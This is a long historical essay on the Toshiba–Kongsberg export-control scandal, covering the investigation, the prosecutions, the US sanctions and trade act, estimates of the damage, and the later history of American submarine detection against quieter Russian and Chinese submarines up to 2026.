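*The Toshiba Case*, an article by a CIA analyst who worked on the affair, gives a chronology of the American investigation, which began at about the same time. In early to mid-1986 American intelligence received the first reports that the Soviets had acquired a large number of important machine tools. The United States raised the matter with Japan, which denied it. In December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, went back with better evidence, but Japan rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 American officials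 presented their evidence against both companies at a high-level CoCom meeting in Paris.

Norway acted first. Its prosecutor general ordered a police investigation on 27 February, according to the dated list of each country's actions in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). Japan kept denying the sales until the story reached the newspapers. The Christian Science Monitor mentions a *Washington Times* article of 20 March, while Wrubel says the affair became public only when a Detroit newspaper reported it on 27 April. The earlier date fits better, because Japan reopened its investigation in early April.

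Toshiba Machine then lied to MITI again, in statements stamped with its president's seal. On 30 April police raided 14 of its offices and employees' homes and took two roomfuls of evidence. They questioned one employee for 22 days. Confessions followed, and by July Japan had admitted the violations.

Pentagon officials, however, said that a series of clues, not a letter, had led them to the companies. In the version that King's College London repeats, the Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence.

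The documents support the view that a whistleblower, Kumagai, and not submarine noise, led to the discovery of the sales. According to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the participants agreed to destroy their papers after Kumagai told CoCom about the sales. The CIA chronology begins with reports of machine tools and does not mention submarine noise. Analysts might have inferred from the noise that Soviet propellers had improved, but not who had supplied the tools. The US Navy had known since 1981 that the Victor III was quiet, but this had not led anyone to Toshiba Machine.

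It is still unclear whether the CIA's first reports came from Kumagai's letter, because censors removed parts of the analyst's article before its release. *Sanctions against Toshiba*, a Harvard teaching case (Scott 1991), gives the CIA much of the credit for uncovering the scandal, but the letter could still have come earlier. Japan had dismissed a lone informant in 1986 and reopened the matter only after a foreign government provided evidence and the case then became public.

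### Why the main sale escaped prosecution

On 15 May 1987 Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 communist countries for one year, including the supply of spare parts and servicing. It stopped C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months, and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. It was odd to punish C. Itoh more heavily than Wako if Toshiba's investigators were right to conclude that Wako had known all about the deception and that C. Itoh had apparently known nothing.

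Toshiba Machine's president resigned the same day. The parent company's chairman and president followed on 1 July. The chairman said American pressure had not prompted his decision, although the US Senate had voted to punish Toshiba the day before.

Police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in late May 1987, and on 22 March 1988 the Tokyo District Court convicted them and the company. The charges covered only two later deliveries, because the three-year limit for prosecuting an illegal export had run out for the milling machines themselves. Toshiba Machine had made both deliveries after Soviet engineers inspected the nine-axis machines and complained. It shipped 12 cutter heads from Yokohama on 20 June 1984, and in early July its staff gave manuals and computer programs to a Baltic Shipyard employee at Wako's Moscow office. The arrests came less than four weeks before the third anniversary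 of the June shipment.

The parts and programs were worth about 24 million yen, or 0.6 per cent of the four machines' value of 4.1 billion yen. The court fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700. According to the State Department papers, Japanese law allowed a fine of up to three times the value of an illegal export. If so, the court could have fined the company about 72 million yen for the parts and programs, or more than 12 billion yen in a case over the machines.

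Toshiba Machine's lies in 1986 had therefore protected it. If MITI had uncovered the sale that spring, prosecutors could probably still have brought charges over most of the machines, which had left Japan in 1983 and early 1984.

The court gave the two executives, Hayashi and Hiroaki Tanimura, suspended prison terms of a year or less. A Foreign Ministry official told the Los Angeles Times (*Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*) that the sentences were light because these were first offences and neither man had acted for personal gain. The judges added that both had followed their superiors' instructions and that Soviet officials had suggested how to evade the rules. They also counted it in the company's favour that there was "no proof" that the sale had interfered with international peace and security. This is weak evidence that the sale did no harm, since the trial concerned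 missing export permits and the judges did not have to decide what had made Soviet submarines quieter.

The trade ban hurt the company much more than the trial did. King's College London puts the ban's cost at over $100 million, more than 6,000 times the fine, although Japan later lifted the ban for exports to China.

In Norway, Kongsberg's trading arm closed, along with its Moscow office, and the parent company replaced its chief executive. Kongsberg also ended all support for equipment it had already delivered, including the equipment at the Baltic Shipyard, whose contract had promised years of service. The police investigated eight people and charged one, the trading company's sales manager, with giving false information to the licensing authorities. Norway allowed only two years to bring charges in export cases, and officials said no one else could be charged because that limit had expired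 on 4 June 1987.

### The fight over American sanctions

On 30 June 1987 the US Senate rejected a permanent ban on Toshiba and Kongsberg goods by 78 votes to 19. It then voted 92 to 5 for an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have banned the products of both groups, including the parent companies, for two to five years. The next day several members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn.

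The government was already putting pressure on Toshiba in other ways. Tech Monitor reported the suspension of a $100 million Air Force contract for portable computers, and the Commerce Department refused to renew a special export licence held by one of Toshiba's American subsidiaries. But the Reagan administration opposed Garn's amendment. In the State Department papers, it called the companies' conduct inexcusable but argued that punishing them by law would backfire, because allied governments that expected American sanctions would have less reason to cooperate and might retaliate against American firms. Japan and Norway were already strengthening their laws. The administration also thought it a mistake to specify which violations would bring sanctions, because exporters could use the list to see what they could get away with.

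Hundreds of American electronics firms asked Congress for leniency because many of them depended on Toshiba's products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*. Apple, for example, relied on Toshiba alone for the printer in its desktop publishing system. Toshiba had sold $2.6 billion worth of goods in the United States in 1986. Congressional aides thought a five-year ban might cost it $20 billion, which would require sales of $4 billion a year.

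Toshiba owned just over half of Toshiba Machine, but its defence that it should not suffer for what a subsidiary had done had some legal support. Wrubel agreed that sanctions made sense only against those directly responsible, and noted that American law does not usually hold a parent company liable for conduct it did not know about.

Garn's supporters wanted to close the American market to any foreign company that sold important military technology to the Soviet bloc. They had a good answer to calls for patience, since Japan had rejected two private approaches in 1986 and acted only after newspapers took up the story. Japanese courts then imposed a fine too small to have much effect on the company. A company that stood to lose its American customers would have had a much stronger reason to obey the rules.

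The timing of Japan's reforms suggests that the threat of sanctions was useful but that imposing them added little. Japan's parliament passed a stricter export law on 4 September 1987, after the Senate vote but almost a year before Congress finished its bill. The sanctions might still have deterred companies elsewhere.

Japan also had reason to complain of unequal treatment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Picketing electronics but not sardines* accused the United States of a double standard, since Norway attracted much less anger for its part in the same sale. An import ban would have done little harm to Kongsberg because it sold almost nothing in the United States except Penguin missiles, which the US Navy wanted.

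### How officials used the intelligence

In August 1987, as the dispute was dying down, the CIA told White House and State Department officials about new evidence linking Toshiba Corporation itself to sales of microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had reviewed the same material separately and reached the same conclusion. The evidence was strong but not conclusive. If it was right, it undermined Japan's main argument against sanctions, that the parent company was innocent.

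The CIA analyst had warned a senior National Security Council official that members of Congress might use the information against the administration, and the official replied that Congress was getting bored with the subject. Congress soon had the same information. The CIA gave the same briefing to everyone who asked, and the details leaked. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* lists three alleged deals: a chip factory for Czechoslovakia in 1979, a more advanced production line for East Germany in 1986, and a second East German line, which American diplomats blocked before delivery.

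A Pentagon spokesman said the Defense Department, which includes the DIA, believed that none of these deals had gone through. Japan denied any wrongdoing, and the charges remained unproven.

In *The Toshiba Case*, the analyst describes frankly how officials used intelligence for their own ends during these months. Many in the Defense Department leaked the findings on the milling machines to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and anti-submarine technology. State and Defense officials used the findings to press Japan and Norway for better export controls. Some members of Congress used them to stoke existing anger at Japan over the trade deficit.

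Officials also tried to control how quickly the intelligence spread. When senior State Department officials wanted to pressure Tokyo, they asked the CIA to bypass the department's own Japan desk and intelligence bureau, because those offices would have slowed the process. Once the CIA's findings began to hurt the administration's case, the same officials insisted that every assessment represent the agreed view of all the intelligence agencies, which they knew would take longer.

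By March 1988 the pressure on the CIA had peaked. An assistant secretary of defense had accused it of convicting Toshiba in the *Washington Times*, and a senior diplomat had accused the analyst of trying to damage relations with Japan. The analyst then briefed officials from several agencies on all the evidence. One participant reported that Colin Powell, the national security adviser, left unconvinced and worried by how weak the case was. Another said the United States had sent troops into countries on less evidence. After that, officials stopped trying to change the CIA's assessment and turned to managing Congress.

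The analyst was defending work that powerful people had attacked, and may have made the CIA look more neutral than it was. But the article appeared in a classified journal for other intelligence officers, many of whom could have checked it, and the analyst admits in it that the evidence against the parent company was incomplete. The claim about the Defense Department's leaks is also plausible because the department asked for more money to counter quiet Soviet submarines.

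### What the 1988 trade act banned

President Reagan signed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act in August 1988. Its sanctions did not keep Toshiba's televisions and computers out of the United States. Wrubel's account suggests otherwise, because it says that Garn's original amendment, which banned imports from the parent companies, became part of the act.

According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* (2012), section 2443 of the act imposed two three-year penalties. It banned imports of products made by Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, and it barred the federal government from buying from those companies or their parents. Reagan's order imposing the penalties, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, names the same companies and took effect on 28 December 1988.

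| Company | Could it sell its products in the United States? | Could it sell to the federal government? |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | No | No |
| Kongsberg Trading | No | No |
| Toshiba Corporation | Yes | No |
| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Yes | No |

Both bans had exceptions, including spare parts, existing contracts and some essential military goods. The import ban on Kongsberg Trading was largely symbolic, since Norway had announced the company's closure in April 1987. The ban on Toshiba Machine had more effect and covered more than milling machines. For example, the owner of a closed Canadian car-parts factory asked whether it could move its Toshiba injection-moulding machines to Tennessee, according to CBP's customs ruling *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception*.

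As a further penalty on the parent company, Congress barred the Defense Department until 28 December 1991 from buying Toshiba products to sell in shops on military bases. From at least November 1989, the law made an exception for microwave ovens made in the United States.

Garn's wider approach survived in the rules for future offenders. If a foreign company broke CoCom rules and substantially strengthened Soviet forces in an area such as submarine warfare, the president had to ban imports from the company, its parent and its affiliates for two to five years. A parent could avoid the ban only if it had not knowingly broken the rules and its government had an effective system of export controls. Toshiba Corporation might well have failed this test even if it knew nothing, because Japan's controls had been so weak. But the rule covered only violations after 23 August 1988, so it did not apply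 to Toshiba.

The act also allowed the attorney general to sue future offenders for the cost of restoring American military preparedness, as estimated by the secretary of defense. But Bown (2023) points out in *The Return of Export Controls* that the more severely the United States punished violations, the less willing its allies would be to add new products to the CoCom list.

### How much damage?

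Estimates of the harm to the United States varied widely. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion but doesn't say who suggested either figure. Bown cites an estimate of $8 billion for new ways to track submarines. MDWiki's *Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal*, a poorly sourced wiki article, links $30 billion to building 30 new submarines in ten years. The other two figures in the table come from press reports that Wrubel cites.

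| Estimate | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | Unnamed | Developing new ways to track submarines |
| More than $10 billion | Unnamed, in the *Washington Post* | Modifying American detection equipment |
| $25–30 billion | Pentagon officials | Anti-submarine development over 15 to 20 years |
| $30 billion | Unclear | 30 new submarines in ten years |
| $1–100 billion | Unnamed | "Damage" to the US Navy |

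The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Adapting existing sonar costs less than building a fleet of submarines. The Pentagon's figure, spread over 15 to 20 years, comes to between $1.25 billion and $2 billion a year, while building 30 submarines in ten years would cost $3 billion a year.

The figures that came with an explanation are all estimates of what it would cost to respond to quieter Soviet submarines, not of the harm done by the milling machines. The United States would have had to spend some of that money even without the sale, since the Victor III was quiet before the machines arrived, so the whole cost can't be attributed to Toshiba and Kongsberg.

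A fairer estimate would count only the spending that the machines caused or brought forward. Suppose the Navy would eventually have needed $10 billion worth of new equipment anyway, and the machines made it necessary five years sooner. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the cost of paying early is

10 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.05⁵) ≈ $2.2 billion

That figure is still about 80 times the $28 million the Soviets paid for the eight machines. It excludes any military danger during those five years, which is hard to value in dollars. If the French machines could already cut good propellers, the figure could be close to zero.

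The Pentagon official who gave the $25–30 billion estimate also said that the sale had saved the Soviets seven to ten years in propeller development, but he did not explain how he knew. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO had once been able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only ten. Writers on the sale also often repeat that it cut the submarines' noise to one-twentieth. If sound spreads cylindrically, that would reduce the detection range by the same factor, so the two claims may be a single estimate expressed in different ways.

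High estimates of the damage helped officials who wanted more submarines and members of Congress who wanted to punish Japan or make it pay. Garn's amendment called for talks about compensation based on the cost of new American defences, so a larger estimate would have meant a larger bill. Low estimates helped Toshiba and the Japanese government, which rejected the American account of the harm, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. By the time of the trial in 1988, American officials were contradicting one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, so their government could hardly estimate the cost of the damage reliably.

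Japan agreed to help repair the harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Ends Pacific Tour, Cites Japan's Assurances on Safeguarding Technology* reported that Defense Secretary Weinberger and Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone agreed in June 1987 to strengthen their countries' anti-submarine forces. Officers from the two navies met in Hawaii at the end of July to begin a joint programme.

### New controls and the end of CoCom

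Japan's old export controls had a legal weakness that long predated the Toshiba case. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that MITI could not block exports just because CoCom restricted them, since Japanese law allowed controls only for economic reasons. According to a study on the National Academies website, MITI kept enforcing the CoCom rules anyway, and exporters seldom objected.

The law of September 1987 allowed MITI to restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security. It also raised the penalties:

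| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prison term | 3 years | 5 years |
| Time limit for prosecution | 3 years | 5 years |
| Largest fine, as a multiple of the goods' value | 3 | 5 |
| Longest ban on exporting | 1 year | 3 years |

Prosecutors could now act against attempted violations as well as completed ones. MITI increased its export-control staff from 40 to 103 in a year, and nearly 2,200 companies set up internal checks. Toshiba Machine had got its first machines out of the country by asking MITI to certify that they did not need a licence. Exporters could still request such certificates, but officials now examined applications more carefully.

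A Japanese police official told The Christian Science Monitor that MITI, which used to answer every inquiry by saying that the goods did not break CoCom rules, had become very cooperative. It made its special investigation team permanent. Even so, a tip from the US government led the team to two more trading firms, according to the newspaper's article *Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers*.

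Norway also announced a new law that would extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten and cover services and technology as well as goods. It planned to check companies at random and add more customs experts.

CoCom changed less. It had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of around $500,000 a year, and it could not punish anyone. At a special meeting in July 1987, its members agreed to improve licensing and enforcement, and Japan offered to contribute more money. But each government still enforced the rules for itself. Kongsberg's dealings with machine-tool makers in other member countries prompted investigations there, which found more violations.

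The scandal also interrupted an American effort to relax export controls. In early 1987, Reagan and the National Academy of Sciences had called for fewer restrictions so that American companies could compete with European and Japanese ones. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official who had spent years tightening controls, complained that "commercial greed" threatened his work. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the Toshiba case had set the reformers back. Warrock (1988), in *Taking Toshiba Public*, found that the quarrel helped delay the trade bill by more than a year. The final act nevertheless set up a process for removing many controls that only the United States applied.

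CoCom's members dissolved the committee in 1994, after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996, includes Russia and makes its decisions unanimously.

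## Submarine detection after the lead was lost, 1981–2026

The penalties against Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg did not reverse Soviet progress in quieting submarines. The US Navy knew by 1981 that the Victor III was hard to find, and a few years later it faced the Akula, which could elude SOSUS.

The problem became urgent because Moscow used Akulas for patrols towards the American coasts. It had begun these patrols with other submarines in 1984, in reply to new American missiles in Europe. The Akulas carried nuclear land-attack cruise missiles, which American early-warning systems could not reliably detect, so an Akula could in theory destroy a command centre or bomber base without warning. Cote reports that American forces struggled to find and track these submarines. One officer told him that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to keep track of a single boat.

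### Following an Akula

The Navy had let some of the necessary skills lapse. When Soviet nuclear submarines were loud, a SOSUS contact and one pursuer were often enough, and the Navy left much of the work against quieter diesel submarines to its allies. Vice Admiral James Fitzgerald recalled the shock in a 1997 speech published by the Naval Submarine League: "We found we weren't so hot." He also cited an analysis of the Second World War that found the Allies had needed seven ships or aircraft for every enemy submarine.

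Fitzgerald had commanded Destroyer Squadron 31, a San Diego unit that tried out new methods on Akulas in the Pacific. Before an operation, intelligence staff told the crews where the submarine had gone on earlier patrols and where they expected it to go next. Once the search began, the ships and the SOSUS operators told each other where to look and listen.

An Akula had no strong, steady tonals, so the first sound detected at long range was often a transient, a brief noise such as a machine starting up. Aircraft then had to arrive quickly, because a submarine moving at 8 knots can be anywhere within 15 kilometres of its original position after an hour, an area of about 700 square kilometres. After three hours the area is nine times as large, and sensors that could pick up the Akula's broadband noise had only a short range. Some ships began carrying two helicopters instead of one to keep up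 the pursuit.

The crews also learned from searches that found nothing. Suppose that a submarine is equally likely to be in any of ten squares on a chart, and that searching a square finds it 80 per cent of the time if it is there. Crews search five squares without success. At the start, there was a 50 per cent chance that the submarine was in those five, but only a 10 per cent chance that it was there and the crews would miss it. The chance that it is in the searched half is now

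0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent

so the commander should send most of the aircraft to the other half. The submarine keeps moving, and staff have to keep recalculating the map. They also need to know how loud their target is. If each search really has only a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that the submarine is in the searched half is 44 per cent, and the map is badly wrong. Navy analysts first developed this method in the late 1970s for aircraft carrier groups in the Indian Ocean, where sound travelled poorly.

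These methods let the squadron stay in contact with an Akula for long periods. But it needed several ships, their helicopters, patrol aircraft and a staff ashore to follow one submarine, so it could not have followed a whole fleet.

### Repairing the network

SOSUS arrays could not move, so the Navy added a mobile version called SURTASS. A ship with a civilian crew towed a long line of hydrophones and sent the data by satellite to a station ashore, which had room for much larger computers. The ships could listen where no seabed array could, but they depended on the noise that submarines made, so further Soviet quieting would have shortened their detection range too.

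Another project, the Fixed Distributed System, put many simple sensors on the seabed. Each picked up sound coming straight down from a small cone of water above it, instead of sound that had travelled through the deep sound channel. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Commercial computer servers help Navy ply the ocean's depths for hostile submarines* describes the arrays as shaped like a large fork or rake and connected by optical fibre. By contrast, SOSUS had hydrophones along a single cable.

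The new design could restore a barrier, but at the price of many more sensors. If each can hear a quiet submarine 3 kilometres away, a line across a passage of 600 kilometres needs

600 ÷ (2 × 3) = 100 sensors

A few older arrays could have covered the same passage against a loud submarine. The system was also of little use for searching the open ocean.

The Navy returned to the idea behind Artemis, its failed 1960s project, and fitted some SURTASS ships with powerful low-frequency active sonar. Quieting does not protect a submarine against active sonar, but the pulse weakens on the way out and the echo weakens on the way back. Even with cylindrical spreading, doubling the range weakens the sound by another 3 decibels in each direction, so the ship has to transmit four times as much power.

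Stefanick points out that a submarine can generally hear the sonar pulse from much farther away than the ship can detect the echo, which gives the submarine's captain time to turn away. Builders can also coat the hull with material that absorbs sound. Environmental groups sued the Navy over the sonar's danger to whales, and a 2003 settlement limited the system's peacetime use to parts of the western Pacific.

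### Seawolf

The most expensive American response was a new attack submarine, Seawolf, designed to hunt in the Soviet bastions. Cote notes that it carried many more torpedoes than the Los Angeles class, because the Navy expected it to find numerous targets far from anywhere it could reload. It also had a higher tactical speed, the fastest speed at which a submarine can detect and identify an opponent without being heard first.

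Tactical speed matters because a submarine searches an area each hour equal to

2 × detection range × speed

Doubling a submarine's speed doubles the area it can search in a given time. But if the target becomes 10 decibels quieter, the detection range can fall to a tenth, and no submarine can move ten times as fast to compensate. Seawolf could therefore extend the American lead over the older Soviet boats, including most of the missile submarines, but it could not keep up with quieting indefinitely.

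The Akula helped to justify the Seawolf programme but also led Congress to examine it more closely. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy acknowledged that the Akula's low noise levels had come years earlier than it had expected. Members of Congress responded by demanding a master plan for anti-submarine warfare.

The Seawolf's cost was already a concern. A news report reprinted in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1992 and 1993* (1991) put the price of 12 submarines at $33.6 billion, or $2.8 billion each. In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Bush administration announced that it would stop after one. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the administration asked Congress to cancel more than $2.9 billion already approved for further boats.

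Even defenders of the Seawolf programme accepted that the main reason for it had gone. Inouye (1992), in *The Future of American Submarine Production the SSN21-`Seawolf'*, urged the Senate to keep the second and third boats, but conceded that ending later funding might be appropriate now that the Soviet Union no longer existed. GAO's *Navy Ships* (1992) estimated that stopping after the second boat would save about $15 billion.

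The Navy eventually got three Seawolf (SSN-21) submarines. The DoD Inspector General's *Cost of SSN-21 Class Submarines* (1998) gives the legal limit on their cost as $7.4 billion and lists another $745 million that the Navy had left out of the total, which brings the cost to about $2.7 billion per submarine. Three submarines could not do what the Navy had planned for a whole class, and it turned to the Virginia class instead. It had bought 41 Virginia-class submarines by the end of the 2025 financial year. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine Project* (2026) puts their price at about $5.0 billion each, in today's money, when the Navy buys two a year.

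### Still behind after the Soviet collapse

Cote writes that the end of the Soviet Union gave the contest a "saved by the bell" ending. Russia could no longer afford to replace its loud submarines with quiet ones, so the United States never had to face the large quiet fleet it had feared. But the submarines Russia already had were as quiet as before. The Director of Naval Intelligence told senators that modern Russian submarines were still stealthy and highly capable (Cramer 1997, *Worldwide Submarine Challenges, 1997*).

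The Soviet collapse also weakened the American effort. Fitzgerald complained that the Navy had taken its budget cuts from anti-submarine warfare and that few people in Washington believed in a submarine threat. He listed ten promising projects under way at the end of the Cold War, including low-frequency active sonar and a new patrol aircraft, then added, "And then the world collapsed!" A 1996 review for Congress described the Navy's difficulties in finding submarines.

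A panel on submarine sonar had already given the Navy a more specific warning in September 1995, when it reported serious problems with American acoustic superiority. William Johnson, who managed the resulting programme, reproduces some of the panel's conclusions in *Change in Submarine Sonar* (Johnson, 2022). The panel found that nobody had both detailed knowledge of the whole sonar system and responsibility for it, and that there was too little experimenting at sea. According to the National Academies' *Lessons of the Advanced Rapid COTS Insertion Process*, operations had suggested that American submarine sonars were performing worse than expected.

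Writers differ on whether the United States had already lost its lead. Boudreau (2006), in *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion*, refers to an "impending loss" of superiority. Johnson (2008), in *The A-RCI Process*, writes in one place that the Navy had lost its advantage over new Soviet-designed submarines and in another that it was losing it. Either way, the collapse of the Soviet Union had not restored the lead four years later.

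### What commercial computers recovered

The Navy could not afford another decade-long sonar programme, so it bought ordinary commercial processors. It called the new system Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion, or A-RCI. Engineers separated the software from the hardware so the Navy could replace either without rebuilding the other. The Navy planned to introduce new software every year and new processors every two years. The first submarine had the equipment by the end of 1997, about 18 months after the Navy approved the plan, and more than 50 had it by June 2004.

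In tests with recorded sounds, operators using towed-array data did much better with the new equipment:

| Sonar | Detection rate | False alarms per run | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system (BQQ-5) | 23% | 1.0 | Baseline |
| A-RCI, 1998 version | 49% | 0.92 | 9 minutes earlier |
| A-RCI, 2000 version | 87% | 0.58 | 27 minutes earlier |

A Navy official said that early tests at sea suggested "up to a seven-fold increase" in tracking range. If the sound spreads as a cylinder, that is a gain of about 8.5 decibels (10 log 7 ≈ 8.5), which would cancel most of the effect of making a target 10 decibels quieter. The claim needs some caution, because Johnson's slides also give a sevenfold increase in computing power, and his article refers more loosely to a sevenfold increase in "performance". The official was also describing the best early results, which may not have been typical.

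Johnson puts development and production contracts for his own sonar programme at $1.2 billion for 1996 to 2006, compared with $7.4 billion for the older sonars from 1983 to 1993, though he had reason to present the programme favourably. The Navy changed the software so often that some submarines went to sea with versions it had not finished testing.

Detection depended on operators' skill as well as better machines. Johnson reports that, in one set of results, 174 ordinary sonar operators recognised 25 per cent of the contacts, while 13 specialists in acoustic intelligence recognised 76 per cent. Most operators had not learned to notice signals that were present in the data. The Navy could improve its results by spreading the specialists' tacit knowledge among its crews.

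Invention did more than secrecy to recover detection range in these years. Anyone could buy the processors, and the programme aimed partly to make companies and laboratories share their work, which Johnson thought competition for limited money had discouraged. The recordings of foreign submarines that engineers used to test their software were still secret, so a rival with the same processors would have lacked them. But the Navy already had such recordings when its sonars were performing badly, so it also needed engineers who could use them quickly.

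Russia built few new submarines after the Soviet collapse, which gave the Navy time to make these improvements. If Russia had launched several Akulas every year, its fleet might have become quieter faster than American sonar improved.

### McKee's forecast

Admiral Kinnard McKee, who directed the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, told Congress in April 1986 that American and Soviet submarines would eventually become equally capable. He said that hunting submarines with other submarines would then be "blind man's bluff", and that at some point "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything". He expected the Navy to use its submarines more for other purposes.

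His forecast was fairly accurate for passive sonar. According to calculations in an article published by the Naval Submarine League, even a very good American system could not detect a future submarine of 100 to 110 decibels from more than one or two miles away. Stefanick writes that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines, despite better processing. He points out that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide. In 1992 a Russian Sierra struck the American submarine Baton Rouge off Murmansk, and in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine hit each other in the Atlantic.

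The collisions are weaker evidence than they look, because American submarines had also hit loud Soviet ones in 1970 while trailing them closely. The 2009 collision between British and French submarines is stronger evidence, because the two countries were allies and neither crew had an obvious reason to trail the other.

"With anything" was too strong, because active sonar does not need the target to make noise, and Destroyer Squadron 31 showed that enough ships and aircraft could follow an Akula. Navies also differed in how quiet their submarines became. Stefanick cites a 2021 Chinese naval study that estimated the range at which American equipment could detect the noise of a slow-moving Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre passage through Japan's southern islands. With narrow filters, the estimate was 30 to 63 kilometres for a seabed array like those of SOSUS and one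 to six kilometres for an array towed by a warship. By the barrier formula, covering the strait would take two to five seabed arrays or 21 to 125 ships with towed arrays.

Submarines did take on other work, as McKee said they would. This was partly because the US Navy had few Soviet submarines left to hunt in the 1990s, a reason he had not given. The Navy put more emphasis on using its own submarines to fire cruise missiles at land targets.

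### Russian and Chinese submarines today

Russia's newest attack submarines belong to the Yasen class, whose first boat is the Severodvinsk. In June 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then responsible for defending North America, told Congress that these submarines were "very quiet, nearly on par with ours". Commanders asking for money tend to stress threats, but his judgement agrees with other evidence. American naval intelligence estimated in 2009 that Russia's new Borei missile submarines would be only slightly noisier than the Severodvinsk. Stefanick infers that the Borei may be approaching American standards of quietness.

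The Borei also shows that Russian designers still knew how to build a quiet submarine after the Soviet collapse, although lack of money had slowed construction for years. According to an article on the message board of the IUSS-CAESAR Alumni Association, the builders were so short of money that they used hull sections and propulsion parts from cancelled Akulas in the first two boats. The article therefore classes the Borei as "generation 3.5" rather than a fully new generation.

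China's submarines are harder to judge. In 2009 American naval intelligence rated its Jin-class missile submarine as easier to detect than the Akula. A Chinese source from the early 2000s claimed that the Jin's noise had fallen to 120 decibels, about the same as a Los Angeles-class boat, but no scale or speed was stated, so the figure does not settle the question. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were "not so loud" that the Navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis began. He was arguing that the Navy should follow each one from port, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. In a 2023 report published by the US Naval War College's China institute, Christopher Carlson and Howard Wang concluded that China was "on the verge" of producing world-class nuclear submarines.

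Russian help could let China close the remaining gap sooner. China bought Russian Kilo-class diesel submarines in the 1990s, and in September 2024 Kurt Campbell, then the US deputy secretary of state, said that Russia was giving China submarine technology in return for its support during the war in Ukraine. He did not say what the technology was. Drawings would be less useful than Russian engineers who could show Chinese shipyards how to find and correct faults. Stefanick thinks China could acquire the skills even without Russian help, as it did for jet engines after years of failure.

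### Stolen and smuggled technology

China has also obtained undersea technology from the United States illegally. In 2007 a California jury convicted Chi Mak, an engineer at a defence contractor, of conspiring to break export laws and acting as an unregistered agent of China. FBI agents had caught his brother about to fly to China with an encrypted disc of documents, including some on a quiet electric drive for warships. The documents were not classified, and Mak's lawyers argued that some of the information was already public. In 2008 a judge sentenced Mak to more than 24 years in prison.

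Shuren Qin, a Chinese businessman living in Massachusetts, bought at least 60 American hydrophones for Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research for the Chinese military. He hid the real customer from the supplier and had no export licence. In 2021 he pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, and was sentenced to two years in prison. Like the Soviet purchases of the 1980s, his involved a small trading company, a false description and a customer that needed the goods for its own work.

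In the best-known recent American case, which did not involve China, a Navy nuclear engineer named Jonathan Toebbe wrote to a foreign government in 2020, offering information about the reactors of Virginia-class submarines. That government passed his letter to the FBI, whose agents posed as the buyers. Toebbe left one memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich. He and his wife Diana, who had acted as a lookout, pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate restricted nuclear data. In November 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison and her to more than 21.

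These sentences were far heavier than any penalty a court imposed over the Toshiba sale, but hackers working from China have little reason to fear arrest. In early 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the US Navy's undersea warfare centre, including sensor data and plans for a new submarine missile, officials told the *Washington Post*. A hacker can copy as much in a few weeks as Walker photographed in years.

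### Can missile submarines still hide?

Stefanick argued in 2025 that missile submarines will remain able to survive and retaliate for at least 20 years. His case rests partly on the size of the sea. He imagines five Russian missile submarines spread over 3 million square kilometres, with two American attack submarines searching each one's patrol area of 600,000. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. If the targets stayed still, a complete search would take

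600,000 ÷ (2 × 200) = 1,500 hours, or about 63 days

A moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched, so they would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular one. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent. These estimates are optimistic for the hunters, since Stefanick assumes no false alarms, no decoys and no attacks on the searching submarines. If the hunters could hear only one kilometre instead of ten, every search would take ten times as long. American missile submarines patrol an area about ten times larger than the one in this calculation.

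Uncrewed vehicles do not easily solve the problem. One Chinese study put the range of a large vehicle with an improved power source at about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or roughly 12 days. To follow a missile submarine for longer, the vehicles would have to work in relays, and each would need to signal the next one underwater. If those signals carry 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take 100,000 vehicles. The submarine could probably also hear the signals.

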